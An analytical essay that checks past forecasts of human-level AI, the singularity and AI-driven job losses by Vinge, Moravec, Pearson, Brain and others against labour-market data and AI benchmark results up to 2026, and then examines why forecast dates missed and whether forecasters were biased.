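Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and explosive growth, sets out the best argument that fast growth is still to come. Doubling the number of factories and workers should double output, because the new ones can copy what the first ones did. New ideas raise output further, since any number of people can use the same idea without wearing it out. For most of history, a richer world fed more people, who had more ideas, which made the world richer still, and growth sped up. This cycle stopped when families in rich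 countries began having fewer children. If money could buy artificial researchers, more wealth would again lead to more minds producing ideas.

Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which builds on Hanson's research, adds that growth has slowed before and that a burst of innovation ended each earlier slowdown. The record goes back thousands of years, so a few decades of steady growth don't show whether acceleration is over or about to resume. The argument that it will resume depends on machines that can replace researchers and workers.

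In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus (2021) looked for early signs of such a change. He reasoned that if computers could replace other inputs, growth would speed up and the owners of capital would receive a steadily larger share of income, until they had nearly all of it. His tests on American data suggested that a singularity was not near. Labour's share of income has moved in the direction he described, reaching a record low in 2026. But it has fallen by only about ten percentage points since 2000, and at that pace it would take more than a century to reach zero.

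## Have machines taken the jobs?

Machines had not put large numbers of people out of work by 2020, or by December 2026. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, lower than a year earlier. There is growing evidence, though, that AI makes it harder for young people to find a first job in occupations such as programming and customer service. This effect is far smaller than the forecasters expected, but some of them were right about which work machines would learn first.

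### Which jobs would go?

Vinge expected technological unemployment, the lasting loss of paid work to cheaper machines, to be a symptom of an approaching singularity. By 1993, software for algebra and engineering design already did much of the drudgery in those fields. He expected this to continue, leaving truly productive work to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". He gave no separate date for this unemployment, only a range for the singularity itself, 2005 to 2030.

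In *Technology Timeline*, Pearson (2000), BT's futurologist, predicted that machines would match human intelligence before 2020 and gradually take over both physical and mental work. People would concentrate on the human side of every activity, in what he called the "care economy". Travolution's *Profile* of him, from the mid-2000s, gives the date as 2015. Machines would do both manual work and brainwork, making desk workers redundant by doing their jobs for free. People would keep the jobs that need human contact, such as teaching children, hairdressing and physiotherapy.

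Pearson had already applied the idea to particular workplaces. In Personnel Today's *Expert sees happy future at call centres thanks to IT* (2001), he said that machines would soon handle most calls, leaving the staff to reassure customers and deal with harder problems. He also expected machines to take over surgery and hospitals to need more nurses. In The Register's *Men to lose battle with robots* (2006), he expected "jobs that require intellect", such as programming, to last another 10 to 20 years. He thought nursing was probably safe, and that public relations, marketing and human resources were at much less risk. Since men held more of the threatened jobs, he expected a surplus of unemployed men and "lots of demonstrations".

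In their timeline for BT, Neild and Pearson predicted companies with no human staff by 2012 and an anti-technology subculture, reacting to the replacement of people, by 2015. They expected people to start noticing that AI was causing redundancies between 2013 and 2017. Between 2016 and 2020, they expected autonomous factories to "make everything" and unemployment in Asia to rise.

Marshall Brain, founder of the website HowStuffWorks, expected manual and service workers to lose their jobs first. He wrote *Robotic Nation* in 2003, after his children ordered a meal from a kiosk at McDonald's. In his scenario, kiosks and self-service checkouts handle nearly every retail sale by 2016, eliminating five million jobs. He thought airlines might do without pilots as early as 2015, because autopilots could already use radar instead of vision. He considered general vision the main thing robots lacked,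 and expected most other jobs to be safe until they had it.

Brain expected employers to buy robots as soon as the machines could see well enough to clean a bathroom or lay bricks. He predicted that a $10,000 humanoid robot in 2030 would replace three people who each work six hours a day, and pay for itself in four months. His arithmetic is correct, since eighteen hours a day at the 2003 federal minimum wage of $5.15 comes to about $11,000 in that time. He forecast that more than half of American workers would be unemployed by 2055. He argued that robots would also quickly fill the new jobs that economists usually expect to replace old ones.

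### Moravec's pensions and Hanson's falling wages

Moravec asked who would buy what the robots made. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he noted that after earlier waves of automation, shorter working hours had eventually spread the work around. With cheap and capable robots, the working day would have to shrink to practically nothing. People could try to live by serving and entertaining one another, but service workers depend on customers who earn money in farming and manufacturing, and the robots that replaced those customers would not buy services. In the extreme case, warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford.

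This is a serious problem for Pearson's care economy, in which many people would work in jobs such as hairdressing but few customers would have wages to pay them. Moravec answered that the owners of the robot companies would still have dividends to spend. Everyone else would then live by serving the owners, which he didn't think voters would accept. He expected voters to tax the robot industries, pay out the money as pensions and keep lowering the retirement age until people received pensions from birth.

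Hans Moravec put humanity's retirement around 2050, and a review of his book *Robot* in The Futurist (1999) gives that year as the earliest date. In the 1995 interview in Elon University's collection, he called the payments people would live on lifetime social security. BT's timeline predicted instead that the retirement age would rise to 75 by 2017. Britain's state pension age did rise, but only to 66 by the end of 2020.

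Hanson's 1998 growth model also forecasts wages but, as with its growth rate, gives no date. While computers do only a few jobs, they make the work that people still do more valuable, and pay rises with output. Once machines can do everything people do, no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. Wages then fall as fast as the price of computers, which halves every two years in his example. A salary of $40,000 would shrink to $10,000 in four years and $2,500 in eight.

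The model has an exception that resembles the care economy. Customers may want a real person to serve them, if only for the status. If they keep spending a fixed share of their income on human labour, wages rise with output instead of collapsing, and output still grows very fast. The same technology could therefore make workers very poor or very rich, depending on how much people will pay for human service.

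In an earlier essay, *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) showed how copying could push wages down. An upload is a working computer model of a particular person's brain. He imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who agrees to be copied as long as each copy can earn enough to repay the loan for its hardware and still find its life worth living. Even if only a few lawyers agree to this, they keep making copies until the pay for contract law falls to about the lowest that any of them will accept. There would be more contract lawyers than ever, but many of the original ones would have lost their jobs. Companies can copy a language model even more easily, so the argument would apply to any AI that could do a lawyer's whole job.

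### Employment when the deadlines passed

In 2019, the last year before the pandemic, American unemployment averaged 3.7% and ended the year at 3.5%, the lowest in fifty years. British unemployment was 3.8%, the lowest since the 1970s, and a record share of working-age people had jobs.

Unemployment figures leave out people who have given up looking for work, so a low rate could hide some job losses. The share of Americans aged 16 and over who had a job or were looking for one fell from 66% in 2005 to 63% in 2019. But much of the fall came from baby boomers retiring, and the share rose slightly after 2015, when Pearson's care economy was due.

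The BT entry on Asia was also wrong. Japan's unemployment rate was 2.4% in 2019, down from 4.4% in 2005, and South Korea's was 3.8%, about the same as in 2005. South Korea had more than 800 robots for every 10,000 factory workers, one of the highest rates in the world, so the prediction should have come true there first. China reported urban unemployment of 5.2% at the end of 2019. India's unemployment rate was higher, at 5.8% in the year to June 2019, but Indian factories used few robots.

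One estimate seems to support BT. *The Race against the Robots and the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake* (Naudé, 2019), a review of research on AI and jobs, cites work by Carbonero and colleagues on the growth in robot numbers between 2005 and 2014. They estimated that robots had reduced employment by 1.3% worldwide, by less than 0.5% in advanced economies and by as much as 14% in emerging ones. These figures are hard to reconcile, because most of the world's workers live in emerging economies and a 14% fall there would have produced a much larger fall worldwide.

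Naudé concluded that there had been no mass technological unemployment by 2019, and that AI was unlikely to cause it in advanced economies in the foreseeable future. He argued that machines usually take over tasks rather than whole jobs, that automation creates jobs elsewhere, and that AI was too complex and expensive for most companies to adopt quickly. He also mistakenly thought that innovation in AI was slowing down, so his account of 2019 deserves more trust than his forecast.

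By 2017 people had certainly noticed that AI might cause redundancies. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, of Oxford University, estimated that machines could take 47% of American jobs within 10 to 20 years, and governments and development organisations were soon worrying about "the future of work". But Naudé found no hard evidence of redundancies caused by AI in particular, because researchers were still using stand-ins for it, such as the number of robots, patents or spending on computers.

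Little had changed by Brain's early deadlines either. American shops employed slightly more people in 2016 than in 2001, and airliners still had two pilots. BT's most accurate forecast about work was that manufacturing would employ less than 10% of British workers by 2020. The share was about 8% in 2019, but it had been falling for decades.

| Forecast | Made in | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
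| Vinge: true technological unemployment | 1993 | Before a singularity, which he expected in 2005 to 2030 | Not yet |
| Moravec: retirement for everyone | 1993 | About 2050 | Not yet due |
| Hanson: wages fall with computer prices | 1998 | When machines can do most jobs | Not yet due |
| Brain: pilots replaced | 2003 | As early as 2015 | Not yet |
| Brain: five million retail jobs lost to kiosks | 2003 | About 2016 | Missed |
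| Brain: over half of American workers unemployed | 2003 | 2055 | Not yet due |
| Pearson: the care economy | Mid-2000s | 2015 | Missed |
| Neild and Pearson: AI noticed as a source of redundancy | 2005 | 2013 to 2017 | True of the fear, not of measured job losses |
| Neild and Pearson: autonomous factories raise Asian unemployment | 2005 | 2016 to 2020 | Missed |
| Pearson: jobs that require intellect automated | 2006 | 2016 to 2026 | True of many tasks, few whole jobs |

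### The job market in 2026

American unemployment fell during a year of very fast progress in AI. It was 4.6% in November 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025), and 4.0% in November 2026.

Hiring looked much weaker. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 86,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that revisions took another 78,000 jobs off the totals for September and October. The labour force shrank by 178,000 that month and participation slipped to 61.8%, so unemployment was low partly because fewer people were looking for work.

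The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua not to read too much into one month's figures. Employers had added an average of 47,000 jobs a month since September, and with net immigration near zero, he thought that pace was enough to keep unemployment from rising. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. National totals can rule out mass unemployment, but they can't show whether AI is affecting particular groups of workers.

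### Fewer first jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from monthly records of individual workers kept by ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses them to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks language models can do or help with. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in highly exposed occupations fell 16% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for events that affected everyone at the same firm. Employment among experienced workers held steady.

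In August 2026 they published a revised version of the paper with data on millions of workers up to June. They found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy, but employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. This doesn't mean that 19% of them had lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed group had grown by 10%, for example, a 19% gap would mean that employment in the exposed group had fallen by about 11%.

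The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do workers' tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where AI mostly helps the worker.

European researchers have found a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article on France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that since the end of 2022 permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Total staff numbers have changed similarly at firms that use AI intensively and at other firms. In Germany, the ifo Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) found fewer people starting careers in exposed occupations, while total employment was stable.

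*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for new graduates with the most exposed degrees, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

Others have looked for an effect on graduates and not found one. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They considered the summer of 2026 a good time to find an effect because a new class of graduates was looking for work and AI was common in offices. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for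 one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase by these comparisons.

The Census paper and Fairlie and Wu may both be right. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed but earns less, so the damage appears in the earnings figures and not in the unemployment rate. Also, only some graduates hold the most exposed degrees. If a fifth did, a 5-point fall in their employment rate would lower the rate for all graduates by 1 point, which a household survey could easily miss.

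In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a white paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Claude to do. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the occupations most exposed to AI, but they detected no effect on employment. They estimated the lost wages at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

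That conflicts with the ADP study, in which employment changed and base pay did not. The two are partly compatible, because employment can fall among an occupation's youngest workers without showing up in figures for the whole occupation. But Edlich and Slok found the largest effect among service workers and the lowest paid, and none among top earners. Low-paid workers had received unusually large raises in 2021 and 2022, when employers were short of staff, and a return to normal raises would produce much the same pattern. Their wage result is therefore weaker evidence about AI than the payroll data.

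In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, only about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 6% said they had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion. If 3% is right, about five million people lost jobs to AI in three and a half years, while American employers lay off or dismiss about 20 million people every year. But the survey can't measure the main effect in the payroll data, which is jobs that employers decided not to advertise, because workers don't know about them.

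### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

AI's effect on jobs is hard to separate from the effect of rising interest rates. OpenAI released ChatGPT while the Federal Reserve was raising rates from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by the middle of 2023. Higher rates make companies more cautious about expanding, and companies can stop hiring beginners more easily than they can dismiss experienced staff.

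Technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. Meta announced 11,000 layoffs three weeks before ChatGPT came out, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he had wrongly expected the pandemic's surge in online business to last. Hiring at such companies would have fallen even without ChatGPT.

Neither explanation accounts for all the evidence. The gap in the ADP data remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they control for exposure to interest rates and for remote work. The over-hiring explanation also fits the timing poorly. Companies that hired too many people in 2021 should have finished correcting the mistake within a few years, but the gap kept widening until at least June 2026.

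Other weaknesses are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, so part of it may reflect a general slump for young graduates. Some of the trends began before generative AI existed. The gap is also larger among ADP's customers than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused. AI probably caused part of the fall in hiring, but nobody has shown how much.

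The effect so far is much smaller than the one Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned of in May 2025. He said AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, which means by 2030.

### How much paid work can AI do?

Employment figures can lag behind machines' abilities. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures those abilities directly. They gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

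A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is much faster than any change in the employment data, and the payroll records end five months before Anthropic published that score. Studies of 2027 may therefore find different results. A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI could replace 41.3% of freelancers, because each project comes with clear instructions and a finished product to judge, while many jobs consist largely of finding out what the customer wants. The agent also fails more often than it succeeds, so someone with professional skills has to check every result.

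Students are already turning away from computing without waiting for better evidence about jobs. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in the autumn of 2026 and by 18% over two years, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures that Business Standard reported in October. Graduate enrolment fell by 27% over the same two years, though visa restrictions may explain some of that because many graduate students come from abroad. The figures show what young people expect from the job market, and those expectations could be wrong. If too many students avoid the subject, programmers may be scarce in 2030.

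### Was desk work easier to automate than hands-on work?

Pearson's forecasts sometimes look more accurate in summary than in his own words. He expected machines to make desk workers redundant, but also to take over manual work. Elon University's digest of forecasts from the period includes a prediction that robots would almost completely take over physical work by 2020. Pearson thought jobs that need human contact would last, whether manual or not.

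Brain expected machines to replace cashiers, cooks, cleaners and builders before they could think creatively. Pearson was closer to the truth on this point. By 2026 AI could write software, pass university exams and prove theorems, but no robot could clean an unfamiliar hotel room as well as an ordinary cleaner. In the payroll studies, the young workers having trouble finding jobs were in occupations such as software engineering and customer service.

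Moravec had explained in *Mind Children* why this might happen. Animals' sight and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, but abstract reasoning is very recent. People find seeing and moving easy because so much of the brain is devoted to them, and they find algebra hard because it is new. Machines have no such head start in either, so the skills that impress people most may be the easiest to copy. Language models could also be trained on the enormous amount of text on the internet, while nobody had a comparable record of how people move their hands when they make a bed.

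The cost of robot bodies was not the main obstacle. In 2025 the Chinese company Unitree launched a small humanoid robot for about $6,000, less than the price Brain had predicted for 2030. The robot could turn cartwheels, but nobody was selling it to restaurants as a cleaner.

Some manual work proved easy to automate. By 2025, robots had been welding cars for decades, Amazon had a million robots in its warehouses, and driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several cities. These machines repeat a few movements or work in places that people have built or mapped for them. How easily a job can be automated seems to depend more on how predictable it is than on whether it is done at a desk.

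Pearson's distinction between intellect and human contact has held up less well. He thought marketing and public relations were fairly safe because they rely on emotional skills, but writing persuasive and friendly text is one of the things language models do best. He expected machines to take over surgery, but surgeons still control the robots they operate with. Most people have kept their jobs, including the teachers, hairdressers and physiotherapists he predicted would keep theirs.

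Call centres show how the division of work between people and machines can shift. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. The next year its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had hurt quality, and the company began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human. Both developments fit Pearson's 2001 prediction that machines would take routine calls and leave difficult cases to staff.

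American employment has also shifted towards health care, which became the country's largest source of jobs at the end of 2017 and added 17,000 in November 2026 while total employment fell. An ageing population would have caused much of this growth even without automation, and desk workers were not moving into nursing after losing their jobs to AI.

Pearson's programming forecast was for 2026. By then, AI was writing most of Google's production code, but people were still involved in most of the changes. Companies were still paying programmers to decide what to build and to check that it worked.

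## Why did the dates miss, and are such forecasts biased?

Human-level AI did not arrive by 2020 mainly because nobody knew how to write the software. The hardware came roughly when Moravec expected it, but forecasters could not tell how long the software would take. Some of them were probably also biased, since people trying to build an AI tended to expect it soonest. Forecasters don't seem to have picked dates to fit their own lifespans, though.

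### Fast computers without the right program

Vinge warned in 1993 that the software would probably lag behind the hardware. He thought it far-fetched that programmers would first get a mind running very slowly on weaker hardware. But he didn't estimate how long the software would take, and he based his range of 2005 to 2030 largely on the hardware trend.

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, explained why the delay is so hard to estimate. His argument amounts to a simple condition. Human-level AI becomes possible in the first year *t* in which:

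*C*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*K*(*t*))

Here *C* is the available computing power, *K* is what people know about algorithms and the mind, and *R* is the computing power they need to build an AI with that knowledge. *R* falls as *K* grows, so the condition should hold eventually. Moravec had a good graph of *C*, but nobody could measure *K*, and nobody knew *R* for any level of *K*. Yudkowsky compared forecasters who extrapolate computing power to someone looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

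The gap between hardware parity and human-level AI could be large in either direction. Suppose computing power doubles every eighteen months. If the first working program needs a thousand times as much computing power as the brain uses, human-level AI comes fifteen years after hardware parity. If a cleverer program needs only a thousandth as much, human-level AI could come fifteen years before parity.

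Yudkowsky wrote the essay as an imaginary conversation in which Moravec predicts that AI itself will arrive in about 2010. That is unfair to the real Moravec, who had predicted only the hardware for that date, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in a comment. But the imaginary Moravec makes a good case that engineers with the same amount of computing power should be able to produce human intelligence, since evolution did it without any foresight.

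Yudkowsky answered that, in that case, supercomputers should already match a spider's agility and vision. On Moravec's own scale of 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, matching a spider with about 100,000 neurons takes 100 MIPS. Desktop computers reached that speed in the mid-1990s, but no robot of that decade could run and hunt like a spider.

Luu found in *Futurist predictions* that futurists who applied one big idea to everything, such as the importance of Moore's Law, generally did poorly whether or not the idea was right. Moravec was right about how fast computers would improve, but he couldn't work out from that when someone would write the program.

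### Did hardware level off?

Vinge expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s if no singularity was coming, because chips would become too complex to design. Signal processing might be awesome, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably remember the period as a golden age, though progress would end there.

One curve, processor clock speed, did level off on his schedule. Intel's first Pentium chips ran at up to 66 megahertz in 1993, and by late 2004 a Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, nearly sixty times as fast. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop chips ran at only about 6 gigahertz.

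The cause was heat, not the difficulty of design. Until about 2005, engineers could lower the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so a chip of a given size used about the same power as before. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down because transistors leak too much current at very low voltages. Chipmakers could still fit more transistors on a chip, so they put several processors on each one, and programmers began using graphics chips for general calculation.

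Total computing power therefore kept rising, and the levelling-off Vinge meant did not happen. This is only weak evidence for a singularity, because chips could keep improving even if one never happens. In 2010 the world looked much like his golden age, with excellent digital video and no machine that seemed awake.

### What changed after 2012?

The software that finally worked came from machine learning. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a neural network called AlexNet on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards designed for video games. The network guessed what each photograph showed, and the training program compared the guess with the label and slightly adjusted the network's 60 million connection strengths to make the right answer more likely next time. In that year's main image-recognition contest, AlexNet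 had an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

Language models learn in a similar way, but by predicting the next word of a text. The text already contains the right answer, so developers could train on a large part of the internet without anyone having to label it.

Developers also used far more computing power. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, and training GPT-3 eight years later took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, roughly 600,000 times as many. Computing performance per dollar rose only about fifteenfold in that time, so most of the increase came from spending more and using the chips differently. Better algorithms reduced the computing needed for a given result. By 2019 a new network could match AlexNet with one forty-fourth of the computing, according to Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI.

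Moravec foresaw cheap computing power and training on supercomputers, but not the spending. Nobody who forecast a singularity by the late 2010s based the date on training a neural network on billions of pages of text.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, came closer to describing the machine, though he didn't try to predict when it would arrive. In a 1961 discussion quoted by Muehlhauser, he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new kind of computer, in which no single component would have a simple function and groups of components would do the work together. That is a fair description of a neural network. Shannon thought that designing one might take "very penetrating insights".

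### Was computing power the wrong thing to watch?

The success of large neural networks gives forecasters who start from computing power a good reply to Yudkowsky. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on Yudkowsky's essay, argued that computing power was the biggest source of change and deserved the most attention, because it had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human effort going into AI had grown by only a few. More computing power also lets researchers run more experiments and makes new algorithms worth trying, so some progress in software results from better hardware.

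Christiano used tests of chess programs to compare progress in hardware and software. Someone with a modern program could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on computing, and someone with modern hardware could have won with far less than a thousandth. Hardware therefore mattered more for reducing the spending needed to win. But almost no amount of computing power would bring the old programs up to the standard of 2015, so software mattered more for reaching that standard.

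Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, asked whether chatbots like ELIZA could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm benefits from extra computing power only up to a point, and that new algorithms mostly raise that point. This fits the history well, since researchers had to find a design worth scaling up before GPT-3 could show how much scale could achieve.

Ajeya Cotra, of Open Philanthropy, got the hardware about right and the algorithms wrong in a 2020 forecast. She used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing it would take to train a "transformative" AI, then worked out when developers could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance of such an AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

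By early 2026 those dates looked too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computing. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's result, which came from matching an old network's performance on a task that was by then easy. Algorithms had improved much faster on the hard tasks at the frontier.

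Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective computing power (hardware and algorithms combined) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, a difference of nearly 700-fold over six years. When John Crox put the newer growth rates into a later version of the model, the date moved to 2030.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, found this encouraging, because correcting one or two numbers was enough to produce a plausible date. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part is estimating how much computing human-level AI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. We can't settle the argument from the growth rates, because nobody will know how much computing is required until someone has built human-level AI. Still, the case supports Yudkowsky's point about method. People who thought hardware was the main thing missing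 expected AI too early, and Cotra probably expected it too late because she underestimated how fast knowledge would grow.

### Do people expect AI just in time to save them?

Critics often suspect that people predict a singularity soon because they hope it will save them from dying. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, gave a talk about people who had publicly predicted when they would copy their minds into computers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later reported that Maes had compared each person's date with the year they would turn seventy, and that the two matched in every case.

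Maes didn't keep the data, so Kelly gathered his own and published the idea on The Technium as a "law" named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. The Maes-Garreau law holds that most favourable predictions about future technology will fall within the predictor's lifetime. In about half of Kelly's cases, the predicted date of the singularity fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming the predictor lived to 100. This is weak support for the law, because under that assumption a forty-year-old in 2007 had sixty years left, so any date up to 2067 would count.

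In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested Maes's stronger version, in which the predicted date falls close to the predictor's death. They compared the predicted date with the predictor's expected death for the 55 predictions of human-level AI where they could estimate life expectancy. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death, before or after. If the gaps had been spread evenly over sixty years, about 17% would have.

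If everyone chose a date near the end of their life, older people would predict much shorter waits than younger people. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the same collection, the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

Neither test rules out Kelly's weaker version, because a predicted date decades before the predictor's death is still within their lifetime. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* adds that the bias might be stronger for mind copying or the singularity, which could save a person's life more directly than human-level AI would.

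The best-known forecasters of a singularity don't fit the stronger version very well either. Kurzweil, who would be 97 in 2045, is the best example. Vinge, who died in 2024, would have been about 60 to 86 during the years his forecast covered. Goertzel turned 50 in 2016 and Yudkowsky turned 41 in 2020, so neither needed a singularity that early to live to see one.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

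Another common suspicion is that forecasters choose dates near enough to attract interest but too distant to embarrass them while they are still working. Armstrong and Sotala found better evidence for this. They started with 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint of any range.

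Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). The pattern was nearly the same for both groups, and similar for the 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala called the experts' cluster weak evidence of a preference for that range, but found the resemblance to the non-experts more worrying. If expertise helped, the experts' dates should have differed from the non-experts' or at least agreed with one another, but they were often fifty years apart.

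The size of the cluster depends partly on how Armstrong handled ranges. His rule turns Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 into 2017, a year Vinge never gave. That is 24 years after the prediction, so it falls inside the cluster. AI Impacts removed duplicates and survey averages, leaving 65 predictions, and recorded the year by which each person seemed to consider AI more likely than not. With these changes, the median predicted wait was 30 years.

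Thirty years is also the figure in what Yudkowsky calls Platt's law, that any forecast will put AI thirty years in the future. Charles Platt's remark, as Vinge reported it, was only about how long people had been making such claims. Cotra's 2020 forecast fits the law well, with a median of about 2050.

Forecasters who keep predicting the same wait for human-level AI aren't necessarily biased. An atom of promethium-145 lasts about 25 years on average, and one that hasn't decayed after ten years will still last another 25 on average. If AI depends on a similarly unpredictable discovery, a sensible forecaster might keep giving the same wait. But a forecaster who relies on a hardware trend should stick to a date, as Kurzweil has done with 2029, so the wait should get shorter every year.

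Armstrong and Sotala made a related distinction between "grind" and insight. People can often predict how long a large amount of ordinary work will take, but not when someone will have a new idea. Their example in 2012 was the Riemann hypothesis, which seemed unlikely to be solved soon because it was so old. Forecasters were still expecting a proof in 2035 when Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026.

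### Whose forecasts were they?

These statistics all come from one collection of 65 forecasts, most of which came from a few groups of people. Muehlhauser counted 5 by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by the close-knit futurists of the 1990s, 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, and 29 others. Those counts add up to 75 rather than 65, so the number of others was probably 19. That would fit his statement that the first three groups made up about 70% of the total, since their 46 forecasts are 71% of 65.

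Nearly two-thirds of the forecasts came from one circle of friends and one series of interviews. The collection can't show what AI researchers in general believed, because most of them never published a date.

People who volunteer a forecast also tend to have something exciting to say. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, about half the surveys gave later dates, typically by around a decade. Studying only the forecasts for the late 2010s means selecting the earliest part of an already optimistic sample, which would contain bad misses even if the average forecaster were unbiased.

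### Did the builders give the shortest dates?

People trying to build human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), tended to expect it sooner than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares forecasts made since 2000. The median date was 2033 for people working on AGI, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. The groups were small, with only six futurists and six people in the last group, but the futurists did not expect human-level AI any later than the people working on it.

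The individual forecasts show a similar pattern, though some are for human-level AI and others for a singularity.

| Forecaster | Made in | Years ahead | Occupation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voss | 2007 | 5 to 10 | Building an AI |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | 7 to 9, as the likeliest | Designing an AI |
| Goertzel | 2006 or 2007 | 10 | Building an AI |
| Clemmensen | 1996 | Up to 10 | Systems architect |
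| Pearson | 2005 and 2006 | 15 and 9 | Company futurologist |
| Legg | 2009 | 19, on average | AI researcher |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 24 | Inventor and writer |
| Vinge | 1993 | 12 to 37 | Mathematician and novelist |
| Bostrom | 1997 | Up to 36 | Philosopher |
| Eder | 1993 | 42 | Writer |

Voss, Yudkowsky and Goertzel each had their own design and expected success within about ten years. Clemmensen and Pearson gave similar dates without building anything, so having a project can't be the only cause of short forecasts. Legg's forecast was for a date about twice as far away.

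The builders' dates were wrong, which counts against the idea that they knew something other people didn't. Selection probably explains part of the pattern, because someone who expects human-level AI in 2100 is unlikely to start a company to build it. Builders also have to persuade investors and recruits that success is near.

Armstrong and Sotala mention direct involvement in a project as another likely cause, since managers often estimate a project's length well as long as they aren't directly involved in it. Yudkowsky looks like an example of this effect, because he brought his date forward to 2008 once he thought he knew how to build the AI himself.

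### Were the later dates any better?

Forecasters who gave later dates were right that human-level AI would not arrive by 2020. But a forecast for 2050 can't have missed its date by 2026, so it is unfair to count every early forecast as a mistake and every later one as a success.

Legg's forecast of 2028 and Kurzweil's of 2029 could still come true, and both look more likely than they did in 2020. If Kurzweil is right, it will be partly by luck, because computing power became cheaper much more slowly than he predicted. Vinge could also still be right, since his range runs to the end of 2030.

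People who expected human-level AI around the middle of the century have already underestimated some of the steps towards it. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes a 2022 survey of 33 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting political events. Their median forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, and their predictions about growth in the computing power used in training soon proved wrong. If human-level AI arrives before the middle of 2034, Voss's outer date of 2017 will have been closer than Cotra's median of 2052.

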